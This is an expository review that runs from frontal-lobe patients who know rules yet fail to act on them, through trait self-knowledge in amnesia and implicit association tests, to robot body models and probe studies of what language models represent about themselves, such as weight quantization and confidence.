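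Maia and McClelland suggest that these patients have trouble with *reversal learning*, changing a response when it is no longer rewarded. The $100 decks look best at first, so players have to give up a choice that has worked. In a simpler test by Edmund Rolls and his colleagues, people gained points by touching one pattern on a screen and leaving another alone, until the researchers swapped the two. Patients with damage low in the frontal lobes could report that the rule had changed, but they didn't change what they did. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah then reordered the cards in the gambling task so that the $100 decks no longer had an early advantage. With this change, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people.

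Bechara and colleagues answer that switching away from a bad option needs an emotional "stop" signal. They also point out that many of these patients do well on the card-sorting test, where the rule changes too. Maia and McClelland reply that the sorting test requires people to attend to a different feature, such as shape instead of colour, and that this shift depends on another part of the frontal lobes. Maia and McClelland's account fits the shuffled game better, but it does not explain why patients who can report a reversal cannot use that knowledge to change course. They say this question is still open.

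### Repeating an instruction and ignoring it

Other patients ignore a rule they have just been told. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked people with frontal damage to raise a hand when a light came on. A patient might say "I must raise my hand!" and not move. The psychologist Alan Baddeley described a man who was given scissors and string and asked not to cut the string yet. He started cutting, and when someone corrected him, he agreed that he was not supposed to cut it but kept cutting. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, call this *goal neglect*, which means disregarding a task requirement despite having understood it.

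These incidents are hard to study because nobody can predict them. Duncan and Baddeley describe a task that produces them more often in *The central executive component of working memory*. A new pair of letters or digits appears side by side every 0.4 seconds, and the participant reads aloud only the letters on one side. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign appears. A plus means the participant should watch the right side from then on, and a minus means the left.

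Of 90 healthy adults, 15 ignored the sign throughout the first 12 trials, and 14 of those 15 stayed on the side where they had started. Five of seven patients with frontal-lobe damage also failed to follow the sign.

The 15 healthy adults had not forgotten the rule. They had to state it correctly before the test began, and two pieces of paper lay on the table throughout, with the word PLUS on the right and MINUS on the left. After failing, all 15 stated the rule correctly again. Some improved when the experimenters merely asked them to repeat it or to comment on how they had done, which would not have helped someone who had forgotten it. Seven of the 15 then began to follow the sign and kept doing so. People who failed were also able to do the task. In a group aged 60 to 70, everyone eventually succeeded once the experimenter pointed out their mistakes. Duncan and Baddeley report checking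 memory of the rule after failure only for healthy people, so it is less certain that the five patients still remembered it.

Competition between instructions may be part of the cause. In another version, participants also had to press a key when a dot appeared. In the first set of trials, they missed an average of 3.2 early dots if the experimenter had explained the dots before the letter rules, and 6.6 if the experimenter had explained them last. Everyone could still describe what to do about the dots. Duncan and Baddeley suggest that the frontal lobes help to select which of several goals will control behaviour, especially in an unfamiliar task, so an instruction can be in memory without being selected.

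Goal neglect is a common human failing, and frontal damage seems to make it more likely. Among the 90 healthy adults, it was almost certain in those who scored far below average on a problem-solving test and never occurred in those who scored far above average.

### Breaking a norm without noticing

Beer, John and colleagues, in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and Social Behavior* (2006), tested whether people with frontal damage know how they are behaving. They compared four men with orbitofrontal damage, four patients with damage to the sides of the frontal lobes, and eight healthy people. Everyone first read 34 personal questions and rated how much intimate information they would reveal if a stranger asked. A stranger then asked them nine of the questions, such as when they had last cried in front of someone. The participants knew they could refuse to answer any question.

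Three trained judges, who did not know that any of the speakers had brain damage, rated transcripts of the conversations. They found the orbitofrontal patients' disclosures more inappropriate than those of the other patients or the matched healthy people. The orbitofrontal patients' earlier ratings of the questions had not differed significantly from the other groups', but after the conversation they considered their own behaviour more appropriate than the judges did. When the participants then watched themselves on video, the orbitofrontal patients' embarrassment rose more than the other groups' did. Changes in amusement, fear, anger and disgust did not differ significantly between the groups.

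Beer and colleagues treat the ratings of the 34 questions as a measure of social norms. But the participants rated how much they would reveal, so the ratings may also be predictions about themselves. If so, the patients expected to be about as reserved as other people, were less reserved, and did not notice. They would then have misjudged themselves as well as failed to follow a norm they held.

With only four patients, the lack of a significant difference in the ratings is weak evidence that their knowledge of the norms was normal. Beer and colleagues also did not ask the patients after the video whether they now thought they had said too much. The patients' embarrassment may have come from seeing themselves on screen, although the other participants also watched themselves and reacted less.

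### Why the knowledge does not help

One possible reason these patients fail to act on what they know is that foreseeing a bad result does not deter them. The best evidence for this is that patients who had identified the bad decks did not sweat more before choosing from them. Bechara and colleagues also report that in certain tasks, patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people. A failure to remember or apply a rule would not explain this.

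However, the sweating is hard to interpret. When other researchers rearranged the game so that the good decks had the most variable results, healthy players sweated more before choosing from those decks. Their sweating may therefore have reflected uncertainty rather than a warning. The patients also did well with shuffled decks, which shows that losses can influence them. If they were indifferent to bad outcomes in general, they should have failed that version too.

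Alternatively, the knowledge may not be active when the person chooses. Goal neglect supports this explanation, because a question that contains no new information can be enough to make someone follow the rule. It also fits the behavior of gamblers with ventromedial damage, who avoid a deck for a few cards after a heavy loss, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner. Even healthy students in Maia and McClelland's experiment tended to choose better on the card right after the questions. But the man with the scissors said, while he was cutting the string, that he was not to cut it. He had the instruction in mind, at least well enough to state it, so in his case the fault must lie in how a goal comes to control the hands.

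A person may also know a rule without applying it to himself. The men in Beer's experiment are the clearest example, since they apparently knew what was proper but did not see that their own answers were improper. EVR might also have solved the written dilemmas as puzzles about other people. This explanation does not fit the gamblers, who knew which decks were costing them money. It is also uncertain whether EVR knew the right choice in his own life, because Beer and colleagues cite Saver and Damasio's study as evidence of trouble prioritising solutions to social problems. He may have been able to list sensible options without settling on the best one.

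Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time, and could do the same with a language model whose stated reasoning does not match its choice. Asking a gambler "Which decks are bad?" before every card should improve his choices if the knowledge is inactive, but should make little difference if he can already answer and is indifferent to the result. Showing people their own behaviour should help most when they haven't recognised that a rule applies to them. Beer and colleagues showed the video but did not follow it with a second conversation, so we don't know whether the embarrassed patients would have said less the next time.

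## Stated traits, implicit self-concept and behaviour

The men with orbitofrontal damage in Beer's experiment seem to have expected to be about as reserved as anyone else, but they told a stranger too much. Most personality research relies on self-descriptions like theirs. People rate how well words such as "reserved", "kind" or "lazy" describe them, and psychologists usually treat the ratings as a guide to how they will behave.

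Someone deciding whether she is reserved could work out an answer by recalling past conversations, or she could rely on a summary she formed long ago. Psychologists call memory for particular events *episodic* and memory for general facts *semantic*, and they ask whether people need episodic memory to know what they are like. Stanley Klein and Judith Loftus had healthy people judge whether a trait described them, then recall an occasion when they had shown it. If people had already recalled such occasions while judging the trait, they should have been faster to recall one than after a comparison task, but they were not. A fleeting recollection might still have sped them up too little to measure, so Klein and Loftus turned to a patient who could not recollect such occasions at all.

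### Describing oneself without remembering

*Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) describes W.J., an 18-year-old who injured her head in a fall early in her second term at college. Five days later, the researchers read her 24 everyday words and asked her to recall a related event from the past six months for each one. She could not recall any, whereas healthy students recalled an event for 96% of the words. She still knew which classes she had taken and who her friends were.

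W.J. then rated how well 80 traits had described her at college. She rated them again four weeks later, when her memories had returned, and the two sets correlated at 0.74. For two healthy women who rated themselves over the same interval, the correlation was 0.78. W.J.'s first ratings also correlated at 0.65 with her boyfriend's ratings of her, the same figure as for two healthy couples.

She might have been describing herself as she was in high school, which she could still partly remember. To check, Klein and colleagues had asked her during the amnesia to rate her high-school self. Those ratings correlated at only 0.53 with her later description of herself at college, so she seems to have known something about how she had changed. This evidence is modest because the gap between 0.53 and 0.74 was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts a difference only in the predicted direction.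 The trait words may also have reminded her of events that the everyday words did not.

K.C. and D.B. had lost their episodic memories of their entire lives, so neither could have relied on memories of an earlier period. The psychologist Endel Tulving had K.C., who had been injured in a motorcycle accident, rate himself twice. 78% of his answers were the same both times, and 73% matched his mother's answers about him. D.B.'s self-ratings matched his daughter's view of him, but he had also lost many facts about his own life. *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self* (Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides, 2002) reports that he could answer only 42% of questions about it, such as the names of childhood friends, while healthy people of his age answered 92%.

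Most people rate themselves favourably, and their children probably do too, which could produce some agreement by itself. Klein and colleagues therefore compared D.B.'s self-ratings with the healthy participants' children's ratings of their own parents. The correlation was 0.30, less than half the 0.64 between his self-ratings and his daughter's ratings of him. His description fitted him better than it fitted elderly parents in general. Researchers need the same check when a language model describes itself in terms that would suit any model.

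W.J., K.C. and D.B. could have formed their self-descriptions from episodic memories before losing those memories. R.J., a 21-year-old autistic man, probably never developed normal episodic memory. *On the Acquisition of Knowledge About Personality Traits* (Klein, Cosmides and colleagues, 2004) reports that his self-ratings correlated at 0.86 over time and at 0.56 with his mother's ratings of him. Both correlations were about as high as those for comparable healthy people. Yet he barely distinguished between the personalities of his mother, father and brother. If he had learned about himself by interpreting his own behaviour as he interpreted other people's, he should have known their personalities about as well as his own, unless he had far more evidence about himself.

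Patients might still draw on memories of past events without knowing it. Klein and Gangi reply that experiments with healthy people found no sign that they used such memories, consciously or unconsciously, when rating themselves, though those experiments too may have missed weak effects.

In *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016) propose that the patients may imagine a situation and notice how they feel inclined to act, rather than look up a stored summary. Asked whether he is independent, a patient might picture himself facing a problem, feel inclined to tackle it alone, and say yes. This would explain why D.B.'s ratings of his daughter hardly matched her own (0.23, compared with 0.61 in healthy families), since he could consult his own inclinations but not hers. It would also mean that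 people's self-descriptions draw on the same tendencies that guide their behaviour. Researchers could test this by questioning patients just after their personality changed, before they had time to learn about the change, but Juskenaite and colleagues knew of no such study.

### Keeping the description up to date

*Memory as Social Glue* describes how K.C., who had been outgoing and thrill-seeking, became reserved after his accident. When Tulving tested him more than ten years later, his ratings of his own personality matched his mother's view of him at that time. He had somehow revised his view of himself, although he could not recollect any event since the accident.

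K.R., a former school counsellor with Alzheimer's disease, had not revised her view of her own traits. In *Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia*, Klein, Cosmides and Costabile (2003) had her rate herself, her daughter and a caregiver she had known for two and a half years.

| Person K.R. rated | Ratings compared with hers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Herself | Her own, two weeks later | 0.86 |
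| Herself | Daughter's, of K.R. now | 0.31 |
| Herself | Caregiver's, of K.R. now | −0.11 |
| Herself | Daughter's, of K.R. before the illness | 0.59 |
| Herself | Son-in-law's, of K.R. before the illness | 0.79 |
| Her daughter | Daughter's, of herself | 0.65 |
| Her caregiver | Her own, two weeks later | 0.34 |
| Her caregiver | Caregiver's, of himself | 0.18 |

K.R. could not name a pencil, but she could describe her daughter and her own former self. She had not learned what her caregiver was like, though healthy women in the same home had. Klein and colleagues conclude that she had kept her knowledge of personality but lost the ability to update it. Her self-ratings were more consistent than those of most healthy people in these studies, perhaps partly because new experience no longer changed them.

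Seven other patients resemble K.R. more than K.C. *Who Are You?* (2021) followed these patients, who could no longer form new lasting memories after damage to the inner part of the temporal lobes. They completed a personality questionnaire five times, and their answers stayed stable over a year. Their answers differed from their caregivers' ratings, but were closer to the caregivers' ratings of them as they had been before the injury.

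It is puzzling that K.C. did better, because he had lost almost all of his hippocampus, which lies in the same region and helps to form new memories. Klein argues in *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* that K.C. had kept his semantic memory and could use it to store new facts about himself, whereas dementia had damaged K.R.'s. He concedes that the cases do not prove this. Keeping old facts also does not guarantee the ability to learn new ones, but Tulving and two colleagues reported in 1991 that K.C. could learn some with enough repetition, so ten years of hearing that he was quiet may have been enough. Alternatively, as Juskenaite's theory implies, K.C. may have consulted his present inclinations and had nothing to update.

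Memory loss may not be the only reason that self-descriptions go out of date. Juskenaite and colleagues point to people with frontotemporal dementia, who have little memory loss at first but are usually unaware of dramatic changes in their personality. They suggest that K.R. knew how she would act but could not judge how her behaviour would look to others. They also cite a group of people with early Alzheimer's disease whose self-ratings did not match their relatives' view of them, past or present. So not everyone with the disease has an accurate but outdated picture of themselves, as K.R. did.

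All these comparisons treat a relative's opinion as the truth. In *Relationship Between Patient and Informant Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Status*, Tolea and Galvin (2020) compared how 79 memory clinic patients and people who knew them well rated the patients' personalities. The two sets of ratings correlated at less than 0.5 on openness and on agreeableness. Tolea and Galvin note that relatives who are asked about someone's lifelong character often describe the person as they were before the illness. Relatives who miss that earlier person may also remember them too kindly.

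### Losing knowledge of one's own traits

In 2003, Klein and colleagues knew of nobody who had lost knowledge of their own traits while keeping other kinds of self-knowledge. *Impaired personal trait knowledge, but spared other-person trait knowledge* (Marquine, Grilli and colleagues, 2016) describes a case that came close. J.S., who had damage to the medial prefrontal cortex (the inner surface of the frontal lobes), had trouble judging his own traits but could still judge another person's. D.B. had the opposite problem, so the two cases form a double dissociation between knowing oneself and knowing someone else. As Chater's objection implies, both kinds of judgement could still rely on mostly the same processes. On Juskenaite's theory, for example, J.S. might have lost the ability to consult his inclinations, while D.B. might have lost the facts he needed about his daughter.

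The case of a man known as R makes it harder to assign this ability to one part of the brain. An infection had destroyed much of his medial prefrontal cortex and about 90% of his insula, the region that Fotopoulou's group linked to awareness of paralysis. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) reports that his answers on a personality questionnaire correlated at 0.75 with his answers a year later, compared with 0.71 for healthy people. He also knew that his memory was bad. But he called himself introverted, while his mother, his sister and researchers who had known him for two decades considered him rather extraverted. He also insisted that he could smell. He failed to identify a lemon while blindfolded, but when the researchers removed the blindfold, he said he could smell it and guessed that sight made things easier.

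People's memories of their past may also affect how sure they are of their self-descriptions. Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023) report in *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* that S.G., who had lost memories from before his brain injury, was less certain than usual about his traits.

As with D.B., nobody observed whether K.R.'s self-description affected what she did, for example by leading her to choose activities that would have suited her former self. R's case shows that a person can describe himself the same way for years while acting differently. To find out which behaviour self-descriptions predict, psychologists have mostly studied healthy people.

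### Measuring self-associations with response times

The *explicit self-concept* is the set of traits that people ascribe to themselves when asked. The *implicit self-concept* is the set of self-associations that researchers infer from indirect measures, such as response times. "Implicit" describes how the associations are measured and does not imply that people are unaware of them.

The best-known indirect test is the *implicit association test*, which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. In a version for shyness, words appear one at a time, and the participant sorts each one as fast as possible by pressing a left or right key.

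1. She practises pressing left for words about herself, such as "my", and right for words about others, such as "their".
2. She practises pressing left for words like "timid" and right for words like "outgoing".
3. She sorts all four kinds of word together, so "me" shares the left key with "shy".
4. She practises the trait words with their keys swapped.
5. She sorts all four kinds again, but "me" now shares the left key with "not shy".

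The test assumes that people sort faster when one key serves two ideas they associate. A common scoring method, from 2003, divides the difference between the two average times by a standard deviation:

D = (average time with "me" and "shy" together − average time with "me" and "not shy" together) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of all the times from both rounds. These invented times are in milliseconds, and a real test has many more trials.

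| Words sharing a key | Times | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "Me" and "shy" | 600, 700, 750, 850 | 725 |
| "Me" and "not shy" | 550, 650, 700, 800 | 675 |

The average of all eight times is 700. Their squared distances from it add up to 70,000. Dividing by seven gives 10,000, and the square root of that is s = 100, so D = (725 − 675) / 100 = 0.5. The participant was faster when "me" went with "not shy". Someone who took twice as long on every trial would have a difference of 100 milliseconds, but s would also double, so the score would still be 0.5. The full procedure also drops trials longer than ten seconds and adds a penalty for mistakes.

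A score of 0.5 does not show that this woman is half as shy as someone else, or that she considers herself outgoing. She could get that score because she associates *other people* with shyness. Many people also regard shyness as a fault, so people who associate themselves with good things will tend to respond faster when "me" is paired with "not shy".

### Shyness and the Big Five

In *Double dissociation between implicit and explicit personality self-concept*, Asendorpf, Banse and Mücke (2002) observed 139 people in a situation designed to make them shy. The participants also rated their own shyness and took an implicit association test. The researchers separated behaviour that people can control fairly easily, such as how much they talk, from spontaneous signs such as a tense posture. When each measure was adjusted for the other, self-ratings predicted only the controlled behaviour and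 the implicit test predicted only the spontaneous behaviour. The two measures correlated moderately.

Unlike a double dissociation between patients, this pattern lay in correlations across the group, and none of the participants lacked an ability. If both measures reflected the same underlying shyness and one was just more accurate, that one should have predicted both kinds of behaviour better. The crossover therefore suggests at least two influences. But with 139 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.17 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak link.

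The two influences could also be, for example, a wish to impress and a passing mood, rather than two self-concepts. A woman who wants to seem confident may rate herself as confident and make herself talk more, which would link self-ratings to controlled behaviour. Someone who is nervous that day may sit stiffly and also link "me" more readily with "shy". To rule out such explanations, researchers would need to take each measure on a different day from the behaviour and under different social pressure.

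Other results only partly fit the same division. Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle reported in 2002 that an implicit test of anxiety predicted how anxious people looked while giving a filmed speech, whereas their self-ratings did not. In *Predicting Actual Behavior From the Explicit and Implicit Self-Concept of Personality* (2009), Back, Schmukle and Egloff tested 130 people on the Big Five personality traits (neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness). They recorded more than 50 behaviours in a range of social situations, and used theory and expert ratings to decide beforehand which trait each one reflected. A single fidget or smile is a poor guide to personality, so combining many observations tested both kinds of measure more fairly. Questionnaires predicted behaviour for all five traits, and implicit tests predicted it for neuroticism and extraversion.

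Self-descriptions therefore did better overall than one might have expected from the shyness study. The two successful implicit tests were for traits with many visible signs, such as nervous movements or a loud voice. Implicit tests may be useful only for such traits, or the other three tests may have measured their traits poorly.

Friese, Hofmann and Schmitt (2009), in *When and why do implicit measures predict behaviour?*, review evidence that the predictive power of implicit measures depends on the circumstances. These measures should predict behaviour better when people have little opportunity or motivation to control themselves, or when they tend to rely on impulse. Friese, Hofmann and Michaela Wänke tested this in 2008 by having people choose between chocolate and fruit. Implicit attitudes to the two foods predicted the choice better when people had to keep a long number in mind, and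 stated attitudes predicted it better when they did not. Because the experimenters decided who had the harder memory task, this is better evidence for a role of self-control than correlations with different kinds of behaviour. However, the study measured attitudes to food rather than self-knowledge.

### Do the scores predict or change behaviour?

Implicit scores vary considerably between occasions. In 2017, Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues retested people after one or two months on measures of self-concept and of racial and political attitudes. The two sets of implicit scores correlated at 0.54 on average, and the self-reports at 0.75. (These correlations measure whether people keep their rank within a group, so they are not comparable with W.J.'s 0.74, which measures the consistency of one person's ratings across 80 traits.) A single implicit score is therefore a poor basis for telling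 someone what she is really like.

Unreliable tests also make real relationships look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the behaviour measure).

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities of the test and the behaviour measure are 0.54 and 0.6, the observed correlation will be only about 0.28. Defenders can fairly use this to explain some disappointing results, but the formula does not show that every weak observed correlation reflects a strong true one.

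Greenwald and three colleagues (2009) combined 122 research reports and found that implicit association tests had an average correlation of 0.27 with behaviour and other outcomes, compared with 0.36 for self-reports. Frederick Oswald and colleagues (2013) found a correlation of about 0.15 for the implicit tests in studies of racial and ethnic bias, which corresponds to roughly 2% of the differences between people. Benedek Kurdi and colleagues (2019) analysed studies of behaviour between social groups, with more than 36,000 participants in total, and found that implicit and explicit measures each predicted a little of the behaviour beyond what the other predicted. The results varied greatly, and the links were stronger in methodologically stronger studies.

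In Kurdi's analysis, implicit measures predicted behaviour equally well whether or not people could easily control it. The analysis concerned bias against groups, so it does not refute Asendorpf's results on shyness. But it gives reason to doubt that implicit tests are generally better at predicting spontaneous behaviour than controlled behaviour.

Even a reliable correlation would not show that an implicit association causes the behaviour. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, that had tried to change implicit scores. Many of the studies changed the scores slightly, but behaviour barely changed, and the changes in scores did not explain the changes in behaviour. If the associations guided behaviour, changing them should have had some effect on it.

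One reply is that most of these experiments lasted a single session and shifted the scores only a little, so any effect on behaviour would have been too small to detect. Another is that an experiment might change how people do the sorting task without changing the association the task is meant to measure. Even if these replies are right, the theory still lacks the evidence it most needs. To show that self-associations guide spontaneous behaviour, researchers would have to produce a large and lasting change in them and find that behaviour changed as a result.

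### One self-concept or two?

Ulrich Schimmack argued in 2021 that implicit association tests do not measure anything distinct from what questionnaires measure, and are mostly a noisier way to measure it. If people had a separate implicit self-esteem, different indirect tests of it should agree more closely with one another than with questionnaires. In 2000, Jennifer Bosson, William Swann and James Pennebaker had found that such tests hardly agreed with one another at all. Schimmack reanalysed several studies that used more than one method and found little or no evidence of a separate implicit construct. He concluded that self-esteem was among the things implicit association tests measured least well.

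Michelangelo Vianello and Yoav Bar-Anan disagreed, citing a much larger study that used several indirect tests and kinds of self-report. Its results fitted a model with two related attitudes, one measured by the indirect tests and the other by self-report, better than a model with only one. Kurdi, Kate Ratliff and William Cunningham also defended the test as a measure of automatic responses, which can be worth studying even if they do not come from a separate store of attitudes. Their claim is weaker than Asendorpf's title might suggest, and easier to defend. As with the rubber hand, people may use the same information differently depending on the task. A questionnaire gives someone time to consider counterexamples and what she would like to be true, while a sorting task gives her less than a second to respond.

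It is also unclear whether the tests reveal much that people could not report themselves. In 2014, Adam Hahn and his colleagues asked people to predict their results on implicit tests of attitudes towards five social groups. They did so fairly accurately, even when their predictions differed from the attitudes they endorsed. If the same is true of personality, a woman who rates herself as outgoing may know that she easily associates "me" with "shy", but leave this out of her self-rating because she does not think it reflects who she is.

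## Robots and language models that hold information about themselves they do not report

A woman who leaves her shyness out of a self-rating could still mention it if asked. Some robots use information about their own bodies to move but cannot report anything. Language models can answer questions about themselves, but they may answer a question about their own network incorrectly even when researchers can read the right answer from the models' activations.

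### Robots that model their own bodies

In 2006, engineers at Cornell University described a four-legged robot that could infer the shape of its own body. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor in each joint and two tilt sensors, but its program contained no description of how the parts fitted together. The robot built that description itself over repeated rounds.

1. The robot makes a movement, at first a random one, and records how its body tilts.
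2. The program builds 15 candidate models of the body that could explain the recordings.
3. It searches for the movement on which the candidates' predictions disagree most, because the result will rule out more of them.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program revises the models.

After 16 rounds, the program used the best model to plan a way of walking. The real robot didn't travel exactly as far as the model predicted, but it consistently moved forward, which it did not do with random movements. The engineers then removed the lower part of one leg. Using the same procedure, the program produced a model with a shorter leg and planned a new gait to suit the change. This was easier than the first problem because the program kept the layout it had already inferred and changed only the limb lengths.

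The body model is information about the robot that guides its actions, because the robot's gait depends on it. Researchers have to infer such a link in a patient from choices and movements, but here the engineers had built it themselves. They could also inspect the model on a screen, but the robot could not answer a question about its leg.

A robot can recover from damage without a model of its body. The 2026 paper *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* contrasts self-modelling with "control-adaptation", in which a robot searches for a way of moving that works, without first representing its body. Someone who saw only the new gait could not tell which method had produced it. Giving the robot a different task might reveal the method, since a robot with a model could plan for the task at once, while one without might have to start experimenting again.

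Later robots build such models in other ways. In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025), a damaged robot walks with its old gait while a motion sensor records how it moves. A program compares the recording with simulations of possible injuries and lists which parts of each leg are missing or faulty. The humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) picks out its own body from several in view by matching what it sees to its joint movements. It then learns a three-dimensional model of that body and uses it to reach for things. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blurred or noisy images made existing visual self-models much worse at planning movements and recovering from damage.

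An engineer could make the damaged robot print its list of faulty parts with a line or two of code. A robot can therefore report what it has recorded about itself only if someone has connected the record to an output. *Know Your Body* (2026) describes a system with such a connection. A network that handles images and text chooses the robot's commands, and the system can query a separate body model that relates those commands to the movements they will cause. Language models usually have no separate record like this. Any information about the network's state has to be in its activations, and ordinary training gives the model no direct practice in reporting it.

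### Language models with rounded weights

Developers usually store each of a model's weights as a 16-bit number. *Quantization* rounds the weights to fit in fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run. An 8-bit weight can have 256 values, and a 4-bit weight only 16. Suppose the 16 values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. A weight of 0.234 then becomes 0.2, and one of −0.378 becomes −0.4. Every calculation that uses the rounded weights comes out slightly different.

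Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, asked whether models can tell that their weights have been rounded, much as a doctor asks a stroke patient about a paralysed arm. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, whose names give their approximate size in billions of weights. They rounded each model's weights to 8 and 4 bits by several methods. The simplest moves every weight to the nearest allowed value, while GPTQ and AWQ use sample texts to choose a rounding that does less harm.

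The researchers asked each version whether anyone had modified it, whether its weights were quantized, and whether the weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. They put each question in 240 forms, varying the wording and the order of the options, and collected three answers to each form. They included the unquantized models for comparison because a model that always answered "quantized" would be right about every quantized version.

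The 8-bit models' answers were much like those of the 16-bit models. Some 4-bit models, such as Qwen3-8B, more often generated statements that they were quantized, but others hardly changed, and the results varied widely with the rounding method. Izawa and colleagues attribute the changes to a general loss of ability rather than to awareness of the rounding.

Many of these models were barely impaired, however, so their failure to mention an impairment is not much like a patient's insistence that a motionless arm has moved. With the version of GPTQ that the researchers used most, rounding to 8 bits changed scores on two standard tests by less than half a point out of 100, and rounding to 4 bits lowered them by at most about four points. Other methods lowered scores far more, and one 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B lost 43 points on one of the tests.

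Izawa and colleagues also showed each model one of its own answers before asking about its state, by analogy with the woman who regained awareness of her paralysis after watching herself on video. This did not consistently help. But the video plainly showed an arm that did not move, whereas a single answer from a quantized model may look normal.

### Reading the state from the activations

To find out whether the networks contained any trace of the rounding, the researchers used a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts a label from a network's activations. For each label, it calculates

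score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b,

where the a's are the activations at one place in the network, and the w's and b are numbers that researchers fit to labelled examples. The label with the highest score is the prediction. The probe is separate from the model, which works exactly as it would without it.

Izawa and colleagues recorded activations while the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of each model processed the same 3,000 questions. They fitted probes to 2,100 of the questions, used 450 to choose the settings and tested the probes on the remaining 450. Probe accuracy was 33%, or chance, before the first rounded layer and rose to almost 100% immediately after it. Accuracy fell in the last third of the network but stayed above 80%.

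The models' writing contained much less evidence of which version had produced it. The researchers fed answers from all three versions to the 16-bit model and fitted probes to its activations. These probes were right just under 40% of the time, though probes on a different network might do better. When the 16-bit model was trained to judge single answers directly, its accuracy was between 35% and 39%. But when it saw answers from all three versions side by side, it could pick out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time. Heavy rounding therefore does change the text, but the change is detectable mainly by comparison.

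The probe also had an advantage over the models because the researchers had trained it on thousands of labelled examples from all three versions. Nothing in the models' original training had paired these slight shifts in activation with the words "4-bit". Izawa and colleagues then gave the models similar training by adding a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, and updating only those. All three versions of a model shared one adapter and received the same text and the same question about their bit-width. The correct answer differed between versions, so the adapter could find it only from differences inside the network.

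Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and later reached 100%, even on wordings held out of training. The researchers also trained adapters on three identical 16-bit copies labelled as if they were different. Those adapters never beat chance, which confirms that the successful reports depended on the network's internal state. The models already held this information before training but had no way to report it.

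The new readout generalized very poorly. The researchers had trained it on GPTQ with weights rounded in groups of 128, and accuracy dropped sharply when they changed the group size to 64 or 256. When they used AWQ or simple rounding instead, the 8-bit models always answered "16-bit". An adapter trained on both GPTQ and AWQ did not generalize to new methods either. Training also made the models answer yes more often to the simpler questions of whether they were modified or quantized, even when they were running at 16 bits.

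So the adapter had learned to correctly label traces of particular rounding methods, but not to recognise lost precision in general. Similarly, a patient might learn to say "paralysed" whenever he felt a particular tingle, and still fail to recognise a paralysis that came without it. The models in the study had to answer without reasoning first, and none had more than 32 billion weights, so larger models that reason before answering might do better.

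### Present, reported and used

Rounding a model's weights affects what it does whether or not the model takes the rounding into account, just as a stroke patient's paralysis affects everything he tries to do with the arm whether or not he allows for it. To show that a model allowed for its 4-bit weights, researchers would have to find it doing something differently because of the trace of the rounding, such as checking its arithmetic more often. Izawa and colleagues did not look for this.

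A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing and never used in later steps. To test whether it is used, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

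In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features a truth probe relies on also affect a model's answers. They told the model Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a second network to split its activations into thousands of features. They ranked the features by how strongly the probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing the shared features reversed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe-only features affected the probe's reading more than the shared ones did.

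Some of this difference arises because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose features using half of the questions and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% versus 8.5%. Both kinds of feature still had far more effect than random features. The probe therefore detected some information that the model used, but also much that had little effect on its answers.

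Other experiments found larger gaps. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied six sizes of the Pythia model family at eight stages of training. Probes could read the target information almost perfectly from the first stage on. Yet adding the probe's direction to the activations had no clear effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, and it made the answers worse in four others. Xun tested only one simple intervention at one place in each network, so the models may still have used the information in a form that it did not reach. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model answered incorrectly, a probe could recover the right answer 74% of the time.

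A network may also use information that a simple probe misses, much as JA's hand could find a touch that he could not feel. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. Probes found little information about the count in some middle-layer activations, but swapping those activations changed the network's answer. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from activations that no longer had any effect on the answer.

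None of these experiments concerned information about the model itself. Confidence is a better test because it reflects how likely the model's own answer is to be right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and measured the probability that each model assigned to its choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline to answer. GPT-4o's earlier confidence was a much better predictor of when it would decline than the difficulty of the question was.

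They also changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly. They subtracted its average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from those on 25 high-confidence ones, then added or subtracted multiples of the difference while the model responded to new questions. The model declined to answer 66.5% of the questions when they shifted its activations furthest towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they shifted them furthest towards high confidence.

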